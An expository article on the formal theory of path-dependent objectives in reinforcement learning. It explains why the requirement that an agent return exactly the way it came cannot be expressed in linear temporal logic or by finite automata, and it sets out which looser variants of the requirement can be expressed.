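# Objectives that depend on the whole path: why "return the way you came" cannot be written in linear temporal logic, and what can express it

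## What does it mean for an objective to depend on the path, and what is LTL?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Most of its theory assumes that the reward for a step depends only on where the agent is, what it does and where it ends up. Many ordinary instructions do not fit that assumption, such as "visit the kitchen before the office", "never enter the laboratory twice" and "come back the way you went". These objectives depend on the whole path, so an observer who saw only the last step could not tell whether the agent had obeyed. Researchers often write such objectives in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about what happens over time, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer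 programs. The first two instructions are easy to write in LTL, but the third is, in general, impossible to write in it.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) includes a test task based on that third instruction. An agent that can move up, down, left or right in a grid-like maze must find a treasure, then return to its starting point by reversing its own path. If it reached the treasure by going up, up and right, it must leave by going left, down and down. A short grammar defines the successful runs by pairing every outward move with its opposite and nesting the pairs around the treasure, so that the first move out matches the last move back. The task is motivated by search and rescue, where an agent may have to get out by "retracing its (safe) route". The agent has already crossed that route unharmed, whereas a shorter way back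 might cross unchecked ground.

### The environment and the trace

The usual mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (in a maze, the cells), a set of actions, and for each state and action the probabilities of the possible next states. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The basic kind, called a stationary policy, gives each action a probability that depends only on the current state, not on how the agent got there.

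To describe a task, we also need to specify which facts about a run matter. A labelling function does this by attaching a label to each step, such as the cell the agent occupies or the move it has just made. A run's trace is its sequence of labels.

Three cells in a row are enough to show the whole difficulty of retracing. Call them s, a and t, in that order. The agent starts at s, and its target is t. Every step takes it to a neighbouring cell, so it can only go to a from either end, and its one real choice comes at a, where it can go on to t or turn back to s. The labels are the cells visited. The retracing requirement, stated exactly, is that the trace has the form

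w t wᴿ

where w is a walk that starts at s and does not contain t, wᴿ is the same walk written backwards, and the episode ends with the last label of wᴿ. The shortest acceptable trace is

s a t a s

and the next is

s a s a t a s a s

in which the agent dithers once on the way out and has to repeat the dithering on the way back. Since w must start at s, avoid t and end next to t, it can only be "s a" repeated some number of times. The acceptable traces are therefore exactly those of the form

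(s a)ⁿ t (a s)ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3, …

The trace s a s a t a s fails because the agent stops one lap short, and s a t a s a s fails because it walks one lap too many. The requirement as stated makes the agent repeat its loops on the way back, which is stricter than safety alone needs, since a rescuer could skip them and still walk only on known ground.

### What a reward for single steps can and cannot register

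A Markov reward assigns a number to a single transition, which consists of the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it enters. The agent tries to maximise the sum of these numbers over the run, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ.

A short calculation on the corridor shows how little of the route such a sum can register. Take the runs with nine labels that visit t once and end at s. There are three of them:

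- s a t a s a s a s
- s a s a t a s a s
- s a s a s a t a s

Only the middle run retraces its outward walk, but all three contain the same transitions: three from s to a, three from a to s, one from a to t and one from t to a. Without discounting, every Markov reward therefore gives them the same total. With discounting, the runs differ only in when the agent visits t instead of s, and each two-step delay multiplies that visit's effect on the total by γ². Going down the list, the totals therefore rise steadily, fall steadily or stay equal, so the middle run's total is never strictly the highest.

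An objective over whole traces avoids this problem because the middle run can count as a success and the other two as failures. We still need a language for writing that objective down.

### The operators of LTL

LTL formulas start from atomic propositions, facts that are true or false at each step, such as "the agent is in cell t". Boolean connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and") combine them, and so do two temporal operators, X for "next" and U for "until". Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026), in *Jaxolotl*, a benchmark suite for agents that follow LTL instructions, give the grammar in one line:

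φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | X φ | φ₁ U φ₂

Here p stands for any atomic proposition and φ for any formula already built. Whether a formula holds depends on the position in the trace:

- p holds at position i if the label at i includes p.
- X φ holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- φ₁ U φ₂ holds at i if φ₂ holds at some position j, either i itself or a later one, and φ₁ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.

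The connectives keep their ordinary meaning, and a trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at its first position. Two abbreviations are common. F φ, "eventually φ", is short for true U φ. G φ, "always φ", is short for ¬F¬φ, meaning that φ never fails.

Three patterns cover many navigation tasks. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) matches each to a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. "Reach t" is F t, the task of a toy car that must get to the top of a hill. "Avoid b until you reach t" is ¬b U t, the task of crossing a small grid with one bad cell. This formula fails if the agent touches b before reaching t or never reaches t. "Visit p and then q" is F(p ∧ F q), the task of a taxi that must pick up a passenger and then deliver them. This last formula allows an earlier visit to q, and forbidding one requires an additional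 clause.

For the corridor, the third pattern gives F(t ∧ F s), "reach the target and afterwards be at the start". The trace s a t a s satisfies it, as it should. The trace s a s a t a s also satisfies it, despite breaking the retracing requirement, because the formula requires a return to the start but doesn't restrict the route.

Pnueli's logic describes infinite traces, since programs such as operating systems are not supposed to stop. De Giacomo and Vardi introduced a version for finite traces in 2013. The two versions share the same syntax, but formulas can differ in meaning, as *NeuroSTAR* (2026) notes. For example, G F p requires p to hold infinitely often on an infinite trace, but only at the last position on a finite one. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, prefers the infinite version, arguing that a run in the discounted setting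 has no end. The treasure hunter's episode does end, so the finite version suits it better. The choice matters little, because any finished episode can be made into an infinite trace by repeating a special "over" label forever.

### Why reinforcement-learning researchers took it up

Littman and colleagues argue that rewards are good for controlling agents but poor for stating what one wants from them. In their example, an agent chooses once between two actions. The first takes it through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The second usually takes it to the goal without entering a bad state, but with some slip probability it leaves the agent in a bad state permanently. The designer wants the agent to maximise its chance of reaching the goal without ever entering a bad state. The first action always enters one, so the second is always the right choice.

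Suppose the designer tries to obtain this behaviour with a reward of 1 at the goal, a penalty r for each step in a bad state and a discount factor of 0.8. At a slip probability of 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. At 0.3, no penalty works, because an agent stuck for ever incurs r at every step, for a discounted total of 5r. The expected penalty from risking a slip is then 1.5r, which is more than the single r from the certain bump, and raising r only widens the gap. The designer cared about whether bad things happen at all, but a sum of penalties measures how often they happen. The formula ¬b U g, with b for "bad" and g for "goal", expresses the intention directly and stays the same whatever the slip probability.

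Others give similar reasons. Shao gives the example of patrolling between points while avoiding obstacles, a task whose reward function is hard to get right and hard for people to read. Jackermeier and colleagues cite LTL's unambiguous meaning and the way large tasks break down into smaller ones. Their suite, from September 2026, covers six methods for training a single policy to satisfy LTL formulas given as instructions, including formulas that were not used in training.

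LTL objectives can be hard to learn, however, as Littman and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose the task is G g, to stay in a good state for ever, and the agent must choose between an action that keeps it there with probability exactly 1 and one that does so with probability very slightly below 1. Under the second action it will eventually leave, so its chance of success is zero. No finite number of trials can reliably tell the two actions apart. Littman and colleagues proposed a variant of LTL in which each temporal operator has a constant chance of expiring at every step. The problem comes from tasks that never end, since in episodes of bounded length a small error in the estimated probabilities changes the chance of success only slightly.

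### Finite automata and reward machines

A formula defines success, but a training program also needs a procedure for deciding when to reward the agent, so researchers translate the formula into a finite automaton. This is a machine with a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the incoming label. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a trace if it is in one of them when the trace ends. It reads each label once and stores only its current state.

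*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an office where a robot has to fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on any decorations. An automaton for this task has four states: "no coffee yet", "carrying coffee", "delivered" and "spoiled". It starts in "no coffee yet". The event "coffee" moves it to "carrying coffee", and the event "office" then moves it to "delivered", the one accepting state, which means the task is complete. The event "decoration" moves it from either of the first two states to "spoiled". Any other event leaves the state unchanged, so reaching the office without coffee has no effect.

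This drawing becomes a reward machine if we label the arrow into "delivered" with 1 and every other arrow with 0. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads the trace as the agent acts and gives rewards according to its state. The same step into the office sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0, so the reward is not Markov in the robot's position alone, but it is Markov in the pair of robot position and machine state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as holding just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into an ordinary one. Standard learning algorithms then apply without change, provided the policy also has access to the machine's state. An ordinary Markov reward is the special case of a reward machine with one state, and so no memory.

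Shao contrasts LTL formulas, which are declarative descriptions of what should happen, with reward machines, which are procedural descriptions of how to reward it. Every LTL formula over finite traces has an equivalent finite automaton, a result that *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) credits to De Giacomo and Vardi, and attaching a reward to acceptance turns that automaton into a reward machine. Formulas over infinite traces translate into Büchi automata, which also have finitely many states but accept a trace when the run visits accepting states infinitely often.

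Reward machines are limited because they are finite. A set of traces is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the traces in that set. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that a reward machine can tell histories apart only by regular properties, and that anything more would need an external memory. They give the example of counting how many times the agent has visited a given state, which a reward machine cannot do without one. Retracing in the corridor also depends on a count with no upper bound, the n in (s a)ⁿ t (a s)ⁿ, which the agent sets on the way out.

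## Why can no LTL formula demand that the agent retrace its route?

After the agent has walked out to t, an LTL formula's residual is what the formula still requires of the rest of the trace. Any one formula has only finitely many residuals, but the corridor has infinitely many outward walks, each with its own correct return, so two different walks must leave the same residual. If the formula accepts the correct return after one of these walks, it also accepts that return after the other, where it is wrong.

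### Rewriting a formula one label at a time

Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018), in *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, compute residuals by rewriting the formula each time a label arrives. They do this in order to translate LTL into automata. When the label is v, the rules are:

- An atomic proposition p becomes true if v includes p, and false if it does not.
- For ¬φ, φ₁ ∧ φ₂ and φ₁ ∨ φ₂ ("or"), we rewrite the parts and keep the connective.
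- X φ becomes φ.
- F φ becomes (φ rewritten) ∨ F φ, because φ must hold either from this position or from a later one.
- G φ becomes (φ rewritten) ∧ G φ, because φ must hold from this position and from every later one.
- φ₁ U φ₂ becomes (φ₂ rewritten) ∨ ((φ₁ rewritten) ∧ φ₁ U φ₂).

Esparza and colleagues allow negation only in front of atomic propositions and add operators to make up for it, but the rule for ¬ given here has the same effect.

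The trace s a t a s satisfies the formula F(t ∧ F s) from the previous section, "reach the target and afterwards be at the start". The first label, s, makes t false, so t ∧ F s becomes false and the rule for F leaves "false or F(t ∧ F s)", which is the original formula. The second label, a, has the same effect. The third label makes t true and leaves F s unchanged, so the agent now only needs to reach s. It does so at the final label.

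| Label | What t ∧ F s becomes | Residual of the whole formula |
|---|---|---|
| s | false | F(t ∧ F s) |
| a | false | F(t ∧ F s) |
| t | F s | F s ∨ F(t ∧ F s) |
| a | false | F s ∨ F(t ∧ F s) |
| s | false | true |

If the agent visits s a s a before t, the residual is still F(t ∧ F s), as it was after s a. The formula therefore cannot distinguish one lap from two, whatever the agent does next.

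A more complex formula would have more residuals, but still a finite number, because the rules only produce Boolean combinations of true, false and subformulas of the original. Suppose the original has k subformulas that are either atomic or begin with a temporal operator. Each can be true or false, which gives 2ᵏ possible assignments, and a Boolean combination is determined, up to equivalence, by which assignments make it true. There are therefore at most 2^(2ᵏ) inequivalent residuals, the bound that Esparza and colleagues state. For F(t ∧ F s), k is 4 (the formula itself, F s, t and s), so the bound is 65,536, although the formula has only the three residuals in the table.

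### The pigeonhole argument

The rewriting rules apply to infinite traces, so we let every finished episode continue with the label "over" for ever. Now suppose that some formula φ expresses the retracing requirement in the corridor, and let N be the number of its residuals. Consider the N + 1 outward walks

s a t, (s a)² t, (s a)³ t, …, (s a)ᴺ⁺¹ t

There are more walks than residuals, so two walks with different numbers of laps, n and m, leave the same residual ρ.

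1. The trace (s a)ⁿ t (a s)ⁿ retraces its outward walk, so φ accepts it.
2. The return (a s)ⁿ, followed by "over" for ever, therefore satisfies ρ.
3. Since ρ is also the residual after (s a)ᵐ t, φ accepts (s a)ᵐ t (a s)ⁿ.
4. In that trace the agent makes m laps out and n laps back, which breaks the requirement.

Therefore φ does not express the requirement. Every trace in the argument is a walk that the corridor allows, so φ fails even if we ignore how it classifies impossible walks. A longer formula can have more residuals, which can let it classify longer walks correctly, and LTL can express the requirement if we limit the length of the walk. Without a limit, every formula misclassifies some walk. A formula with k = 4 misclassifies one with at most 65,537 laps out.

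Better labels would solve the problem only if the environment's state already recorded the route, and that record would have to grow with the walk. If a label "retraced" appeared whenever the agent came home correctly, the formula F retraced would be enough. But a labelling function depends only on a single transition, and a single step into s is the same whether or not the agent has retraced its route.

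The pigeonhole argument is a case of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s. Given a set of finite traces, the residual of a beginning is the set of endings that complete it to a trace in the original set. The original set is regular exactly when it has finitely many residuals. In the corridor, the only ending that completes (s a)ⁿ t is (a s)ⁿ. Each n therefore gives a different residual, so there are infinitely many, and no finite automaton recognises the traces that satisfy the requirement.

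### Where routes branch, order matters as well as number

In the corridor, the correct return depends on one number. Most mazes are harder. Add a fourth cell b that, like a, lies next to both s and t, so that the four cells form a ring. On each lap out of s the agent can now go through a or through b. After

s a s b t

it must return by b s a s, and after

s b s a t

it must return by a s b s. On both outward walks the agent visits s twice and a and b once each, so even a complete tally of visits would not determine the right way home. A checker must also have the order.

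With k laps on the way out there are 2ᵏ possible walks, each with its own return. A finite automaton that is correct for every walk of up to k laps must therefore be able to reach at least

2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2

different states at t, whereas k states at t are enough in the corridor. For ten laps the numbers are 2,046 and 10. For twenty laps they are 2,097,150 and 20. Put in terms of memory, the ring takes about one bit for each lap, while in the corridor a binary number for the lap count is enough, and its length grows only with the logarithm of the count.

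Varricchione and colleagues apply the same reasoning, which they take from a 1968 paper by Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg, to strings of 0s and 1s followed by a marker and then the same string reversed. Different strings of length m need different endings, so a checker must be able to reach 2ᵐ different configurations before the marker arrives. They apply this to machines with integer counters, which have no fixed memory limit and can do the check, but still need the 2ᵐ configurations.

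### Which other formalisms fail for the same reason?

The pigeonhole step uses only the fact that an LTL formula has finitely many residuals. Many other formalisms share this property, so they cannot express the retracing requirement either.

A deterministic finite automaton cannot demand that the agent retrace its route either, because its current state determines which endings it will accept. An automaton with q states therefore has at most q residuals, the sets of endings accepted after a given beginning. A Büchi automaton may be nondeterministic, so one label can lead to several next states. The set of states it could be in after a given beginning then determines which endings it accepts. There are at most 2^q such sets, so two different outward walks must lead to the same set, and the automaton accepts the same endings after both.

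LTL on finite traces cannot express this demand either, since each of its formulas has an equivalent finite automaton. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi argue that this version of LTL is less expressive than it appears. They propose a more expressive replacement, linear dynamic logic, which allows regular expressions inside temporal formulas and requires almost no extra computation. A regular expression describes a pattern of labels using choice, sequence and repetition, as in (s a)\* for "s a, any number of times".

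The additional strength of linear dynamic logic does not help with retracing. Smith and Vardi (2025), in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, describe it as equal in expressive power to monadic second-order logic, whose formulas can refer to positions in the trace, their order and sets of positions ("there is a set Q of positions such that …"). Büchi, Elgot and Trakhtenbrot showed independently in 1957–58 that monadic second-order logic and finite-state machines define exactly the same sets of finite traces, even though the logic looks far more powerful, as Vardi recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*. Büchi extended the result to infinite traces in 1960. Therefore, no formula of monadic second-order logic can express the retracing requirement.

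Reward machines need a slightly different argument because they output rewards instead of accepting or rejecting. Suppose a fixed reward machine is in the same state after (s a)ⁿ t as after (s a)ᵐ t, where n and m differ. Any given return then earns the same rewards in both cases, before discounting. Discounting scales the rewards of every possible return by the same factor, so it doesn't change which return earns the most. The best return after n laps is therefore also the best after m laps, and the machine cannot make exact retracing the single best choice in both cases.

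The rewards on the way out can still differ, and a sum of rewards can act as a counter. A small reward machine could give a reward of 1 for every lap before t and −1 for every lap after it. Without discounting, the total would be 0 exactly when the number of laps is the same before and after t. But the agent maximises the total instead of aiming for 0, so it would do best to add laps on the way out and make only one on the way back.

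### A task that defeats LTL but not a finite automaton

No finite automaton can recognize retracing, but LTL also cannot express some properties that finite automata can recognize. The standard example, from Wolper's *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (1983), is "p holds at every even moment", where the first moment is numbered 0 and p may be true or false at odd moments. A program that must check a condition at every second step would need such a specification.

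An automaton can do the job with two states, "even" and "odd", plus a third for failure. It alternates between the first two and moves to the third if p is false at an even moment. As a regular expression, the property is "p, then anything" repeated for ever. The obvious attempt in LTL (with → for "if … then") is

p ∧ G(p → X ¬p) ∧ G(¬p → X p)

This formula requires p to be true at first and then to alternate between true and false, so p must be false at odd moments. The formula therefore wrongly rejects the trace in which p is always true.

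Wolper proved that no other formula does better. Let σᵢ be the trace in which p holds for i steps, fails once and then holds for ever. The failure comes at moment i, so σᵢ has the required property exactly when i is odd. Wolper showed that a formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value on all the traces σᵢ with i greater than n. The proof builds the formula up from its parts:

- The proposition p is true at the start of all these traces, and Boolean connectives preserve agreement between traces.
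- X φ has the same value on σᵢ as φ has on σᵢ₋₁. The trace is one step shorter before the failure, but φ also has one X fewer, so the agreement carries over.
- The value of φ₁ U φ₂ on σᵢ depends on the values of φ₁ and φ₂ on σᵢ, σᵢ₋₁, σᵢ₋₂ and so on. Those with an index above n all give the same values. One more p at the front therefore only repeats a check that the formula already makes.

The traces σₙ₊₁ and σₙ₊₂ thus get the same truth value, even though only one of them has the property.

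Vardi recalls that when he suggested LTL to engineers at Intel in 1997, they told him it was not expressive enough. PSL, the industrial standard that came out of such discussions, combines LTL with regular expressions. Wolper had proposed adding a new temporal operator for every right-linear grammar, in which each rule produces one symbol and then either stops or continues to the right of it. In *Regular Linear-time Temporal Logic*, Leucker and Sánchez get the same expressive power from a fixed set of operators that take regular expressions as arguments.

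These extensions close the gap between LTL and finite automata, and they go no further. Someone who wants an agent to check its battery at every second step can switch to one of them, or write a reward machine by hand. For retracing, none of them is enough. A grammar for the corridor needs a rule such as

P → s a P a s

which adds a lap on both sides of P at once, and a right-linear grammar has no rule of that form.

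### Kamp's theorem and star-free languages

A result from Hans Kamp's doctoral thesis of 1968 explains why LTL falls short of finite automata. It compares temporal logic with first-order logic over positions in the trace. Formulas of this first-order logic can refer to single positions, to the labels at those positions and to which of two positions comes first, and they can use "there is a position x" and "for every position x". They cannot refer to arbitrary sets of positions. In this language F(t ∧ F s) becomes

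∃x ∃y (x < y ∧ t(x) ∧ s(y))

that is, "there are positions x and y, with x before y, such that the agent is in t at x and in s at y".

Every LTL formula can be translated into first-order logic, because every temporal operator has a first-order definition. The definition of U in the previous section, for instance, refers only to single positions, their order and what holds at them. Kamp's theorem states the converse, that every first-order formula about one position has an equivalent temporal formula built with "until" and its past counterpart, "since". Kamp's proof took more than 100 pages, and *A Proof of Kamp's theorem* (Rabinovich, 2014) gives a much shorter one. The temporal formula may have to be extremely long, and no tower of exponentials of fixed height, applied to the length of the first-order formula, bounds its length.

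Logicians call a temporal logic with this property "expressively complete". Wolper thought the term ill-chosen for computer science, because first-order logic is too weak to express properties such as his. We could state that p holds at every even moment by saying that there is a set Q that contains the first position and every second one after it, and that p holds throughout Q. This statement refers to a set of positions, which monadic second-order logic allows and first-order logic does not. A first-order formula can pick out only as many positions at a time as it has variables, which is too few to distinguish even positions from odd ones in a long enough stretch of identical labels.

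We can also describe this limit using regular expressions. A set of traces is star-free if we can build it from single labels by union, concatenation and complement ("everything except …"), without the star that means "any number of times". The star-free sets are exactly those that first-order logic, and therefore LTL, can define.

Complement can sometimes replace the missing star. For example, the traces that repeat "s a" any number of times are exactly the traces containing only s and a that do not start with a, do not end with s and never have the same label twice in a row. So LTL can describe an agent that walks back and forth between s and a, but it cannot express the instruction "reach t after an even number of laps". A finite automaton needs only two states, "even" and "odd", to follow the laps, and each "s a" switches it from one to the other.

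An automaton is counter-free if no repeated string of labels can take it round a cycle of two or more different states in this way. Counter-free automata recognise exactly the star-free sets. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) shows how to turn any deterministic counter-free automaton for infinite traces into an LTL formula whose length is at most triple-exponential in the number of states.

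### Does LTL fail because it cannot look back?

People sometimes explain the failure by pointing out that all of LTL's operators look forward in time. A formula evaluated at time t would then seem unable to refer to the route that led there. This explanation suggests adding operators that look backward, and researchers have done so, with operators for "at the previous step", "at some earlier time" and "since".

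Past operators do not make the logic more expressive, because every temporal formula that uses them accepts exactly the same traces as some ordinary LTL formula. A formula with past operators still has a first-order translation. We evaluate the formula at the trace's first position, which has no past, so the result depends only on what happens from that position on. Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi proved in 1980 that over discrete time, every first-order formula of this kind has an equivalent that uses only "until", a result that Rabinovich also derives.

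Take the rule "whenever the agent is in c, it has been in b before". With a past operator we would write "always, if c, then at some earlier time b". In ordinary LTL, the same rule is

(¬c U b) ∨ G ¬c

so that the agent either stays out of c until it has been in b or never enters c at all. Past operators do make specifications more convenient. Leucker and Sánchez note that they make specifications shorter and more intuitive, and Vardi cites a proof by Markey from 2002 that the saving in length can be exponential.

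LTL can also connect the way back with the way out. The formula

F(t ∧ F b) → (¬t U b)

states that if the agent passes through b after reaching t, it was already in b before it first reached t. In the ring of four cells, the formula rejects s a t b s, where the agent comes home through a cell that it has not yet crossed. Facts about the past thus affect what the formula accepts later, as they did in the table, where the residual changed once the agent had been in t.

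LTL can even compare a particular step out with the corresponding step back. For any cell c, the formula

F(c ∧ X(t ∧ X c))

states that the agent is in c just before t and again just after it. Replacing each X with X X compares the cells two steps before and two steps after t, and so on outward. But each distance needs its own formula. Exact retracing requires agreement at every distance from t back to the start, and there is no upper limit on how many distances that involves. To cover them all at once, a formula would need to state that one position is as far before t as another is after it. First-order logic over positions has only their order to work with, and order does not determine distance in general, whereas a logic that could add positions could define the relation directly.

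## Which versions of "come back the way you went" can LTL express?

"Come back the way you went" can mean that the agent must repeat every detour, or only that it must stay on ground it has already crossed. On a fixed, finite map, LTL can express several such readings, because they don't compare positions across an unlimited distance. The formulas below use the cells visited as labels and apply to finite traces. All of them need the same basic condition,

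F(t ∧ F(s ∧ ¬X true))

which requires the agent to reach t and the trace to end at s. The part ¬X true holds only at the last position, because no next position exists there.

### Rules about which cells the agent may use

The loosest reading lets the agent return only through cells it has already visited. The previous section gave the formula for a single cell, and here we need one such conjunct for every cell c other than t:

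F(t ∧ F c) → (¬t U c)

In the ring of four cells, an agent that went out along s a s b t may return along a s, even though it reached t through b. In the corridor, this rule accepts all three of the nine-label runs from the first section, since each stays within cells the agent had already visited on the way back.

The opposite rule requires the agent to return through no cell it has used before. For every cell c other than s and t, we write

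F(t ∧ F c) → (¬c U t)

In the ring, the run s a t b s satisfies the formula. No run in the corridor can satisfy it, because t has only one neighbour there, but the formula still expresses the requirement correctly.

Both formulas grow in proportion to the number of cells, but a deterministic automaton for the first rule grows much faster. When the agent arrives at t, the automaton must have stored the set of cells visited so far, because different sets allow different returns, and a map can have exponentially many such sets.

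A return through known cells can still use an unknown doorway between two of them. To rule that out, we can write a conjunct for every ordered pair of neighbouring cells d and c, where c is not t:

F(t ∧ F(d ∧ X c)) → (¬t U (c ∧ X d))

The agent may now step from d to c on the way back only if it stepped from c to d on the way out. It may still take those steps in a different order.

### Exact retracing with a deadline

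LTL can express exact retracing, repeats included, if the agent must reach t within some fixed number of steps H. Suppose it first reaches t after k steps. It has retraced its route if the trace ends at position 2k and the cells at positions k − i and k + i are the same for every i from 1 to k. Let Xʲ stand for j copies of X in a row. For a single value of k, the requirement is

Rₖ = (¬t ∧ X ¬t ∧ … ∧ Xᵏ⁻¹ ¬t) ∧ Xᵏ t ∧ M₁ ∧ … ∧ Mₖ ∧ X²ᵏ ¬X true

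where Mᵢ is the disjunction, over all cells c, of

Xᵏ⁻ⁱ c ∧ Xᵏ⁺ⁱ c

The complete formula is R₁ ∨ R₂ ∨ … ∨ R_H.

Its length is polynomial in H. Each comparison of two positions uses (k − i) + (k + i) = 2k copies of X. With m cells and k values of i, the comparisons in Rₖ use 2k²m copies, and adding these up for k from 1 to H gives

m H(H + 1)(2H + 1) / 3

or roughly two-thirds of mH³.

A deterministic automaton, by contrast, needs a separate state at t for every possible outward route, as it did in the ring. Nondeterminism doesn't reduce this number, because if the accepting runs for two routes shared a state at t, the automaton would also accept each route followed by the other's return.

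Varricchione and colleagues used mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 cells for their treasure task. On an n×n grid of any of these sizes, with no inner walls and with s and t in opposite corners, a shortest route consists of n − 1 moves in one direction and n − 1 in the other, in any order. The number of shortest routes is therefore the binomial coefficient "2n − 2 choose n − 1". If H is the length of a shortest route, only these routes meet the deadline.

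| Grid | H | Shortest routes, each needing its own automaton state | Copies of X in the formula's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 8 | 70 | 10,200 |
| 10×10 | 18 | 48,620 | 421,800 |
| 20×20 | 38 | 35,345,263,800 | 15,215,200 |

On the two smaller grids, the automaton needs fewer states at t than the formula has copies of X. On the largest grid, it needs about 35 billion states, over 2,000 times the number of copies. Walls would reduce the number of routes, and a looser deadline would increase it.

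The formula is compact because nested copies of X can point to a position a fixed number of steps away. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) considers automata that check every prefix of an infinite trace against a formula. It identifies a similar ability, picking out the position k steps from the end, as one reason these automata can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

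The formula must grow with H, by an extension of Wolper's theorem in *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic*. Suppose a formula's temporal operators are nested at most n deep, and two infinite traces differ only in how many times they repeat one block of labels. If both repeat it more than n times, the formula has the same truth value on both. If the block is one lap of the corridor, the formula cannot distinguish n + 1 laps before t from n + 2. Checking longer walks therefore requires deeper nesting.

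### Cutting out the loops

A third reading drops the detours, so that a rescuer who wandered in a circle on the way in can skip the circle on the way out. To define it, we keep a list of cells during the outward walk. Each new cell goes at the end of the list, and when the agent re-enters a cell on the list, we delete everything after that cell. For the walk s a s b t in the ring, the list develops as follows:

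s → s a → s → s b → s b t

The correct return is then b s. In the corridor, every outward walk reduces to s a t, so the return no longer depends on n, and the acceptable traces are (s a)ⁿ t a s for n ≥ 1.

No cell appears twice on a list, so a finite map has only finitely many lists. This version is therefore regular, because a finite automaton can use the current list as its state on the way out and the remaining route as its state on the way back.

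LTL can express it too if the automaton is counter-free. Cohen, Perrin and Pin, in *On the expressive power of temporal logic*, give a short proof of this criterion for finite traces, stated in terms of semigroups. For automata, their version means that for every string of labels u, there must be a number n such that, from any state, reading u n times leads to the same state as reading it n + 1 times.

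For the loop-cutting automaton, n = 2 is always enough:

- Suppose u contains t, or the agent is already on its way back. A correct trace contains t only once, and the return never repeats a cell. Two readings of u therefore always end in failure, and a third changes nothing.
- Suppose the agent is still on its way out and u does not contain t. If u cannot follow itself on the map, the second reading ends in failure, and the third changes nothing.
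- Otherwise, the second reading of u is a closed walk, which starts and ends at the last cell of u. Let L be the list after the first reading, and let y be the earliest cell on L that u visits. At the last visit to y in the first reading, the list consisted of L up to y, since y and everything before it survived to the end. The second reading touches nothing before y, so at its last visit to y the list is again L up to y. The remaining steps are the same as before, so they produce L again.

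Walking a closed loop a second time leaves the same list as walking it once. The automaton is counter-free, so LTL can express the loop-free version.

We can also write the formula directly. On the loop-free route, the cell after s is the one the agent entered when it left s for the last time before reaching t. The cell after that is the one it entered when it last left that cell, and so on up to t. A return step from d to c is therefore correct if the agent went to d when it last left c on the way out. For every ordered pair of neighbouring cells d and c, where c is not t, we write

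F(t ∧ F(d ∧ X c)) → (¬t U (c ∧ X(d ∧ (¬c U t))))

This is the doorway rule above with ¬c U t added, which makes the visit to c the last one before t. One more conjunct, G(t → ¬X F t), prevents a second visit to t.

A 20×20 grid with t in a corner has 1,518 such pairs, so the formula has about 1,500 short conjuncts. An automaton would need at least 35 billion states, because every shortest route is loop-free and requires its own return. A computer enumeration found 8,512 loop-free routes between opposite corners of even a 5×5 grid, compared with 70 shortest ones.

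Engineers already use something close to this version. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones and ground vehicles, has a *Smart RTL Mode* ("RTL" stands for "return to launch") that brings the vehicle home along a safe path instead of a straight line, which obstacles might block. While the vehicle is moving, the software records its path, replaces curves with straight segments and removes loops. It counts a loop as closed when the path comes within a set number of metres of itself.

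The memory for this path holds at most 500 points, and every 100 points take about 3 kilobytes. According to ArduPilot, the copter version stores no more than three points a second, and after every 50 points it removes those that lie close enough to a straight line. When the memory is full, the software disables the function and alerts the pilot. A user called guanqibuyu reported that this happened on lap 45 of a planned 100 around a 160-metre circuit. The pruning had evidently not removed all the earlier laps, since a list without loops would never hold more than one. Successive laps may not have passed close enough to each other.

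### Versions that LTL cannot express

Without a deadline, LTL cannot express exact retracing with repeats, as the previous section showed. It also cannot express "return by any route except the one you took". Suppose a formula ψ expressed this in the corridor. LTL allows negation, so we could combine ¬ψ with a formula for "start at s, pass through t exactly once and end at s". The result would express exact retracing, which no LTL formula can do.

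If the purpose is variety, the designer could instead require at least one new cell on the way back. This is a disjunction over all cells c other than s and t:

F(t ∧ F c) ∧ (¬c U t)

It is stricter than the original wording, because it rules out a return that uses the old cells in a new order.

LTL also has no single formula that works for mazes of every size. The formulas above name individual cells, so a larger map needs a longer formula. Using the four moves as labels would avoid this, since they are the same in every maze, but the pigeonhole argument still applies. A large enough open grid has more shortest routes between opposite corners than the formula has residuals. A formula with fewer than 48,620 residuals makes a mistake on the 10×10 grid or a smaller one.

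This argument uses shortest routes, which have no detours, so it also applies to the loop-free version. It applies to the rule about visited cells too, because two different shortest routes always differ in at least one cell, and the return along one would enter a cell that the other had missed.

The grammar for the treasure task is a finite description of exact retracing that works for every maze. It is context-free, meaning that each rule replaces a single symbol regardless of what surrounds it, as in P → s a P a s. A set is context-free exactly when a nondeterministic finite automaton with one stack can recognise it. For the treasure task, a deterministic automaton of this kind is enough.

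### Repeating the route in the same order

Suppose a robot walks from s to t, a courier takes it back to s, and the robot must then walk to t again by exactly the same route. An acceptable trace has the form w t w t. This is harder to express than retracing, because no context-free grammar can define the set of acceptable traces once routes branch.

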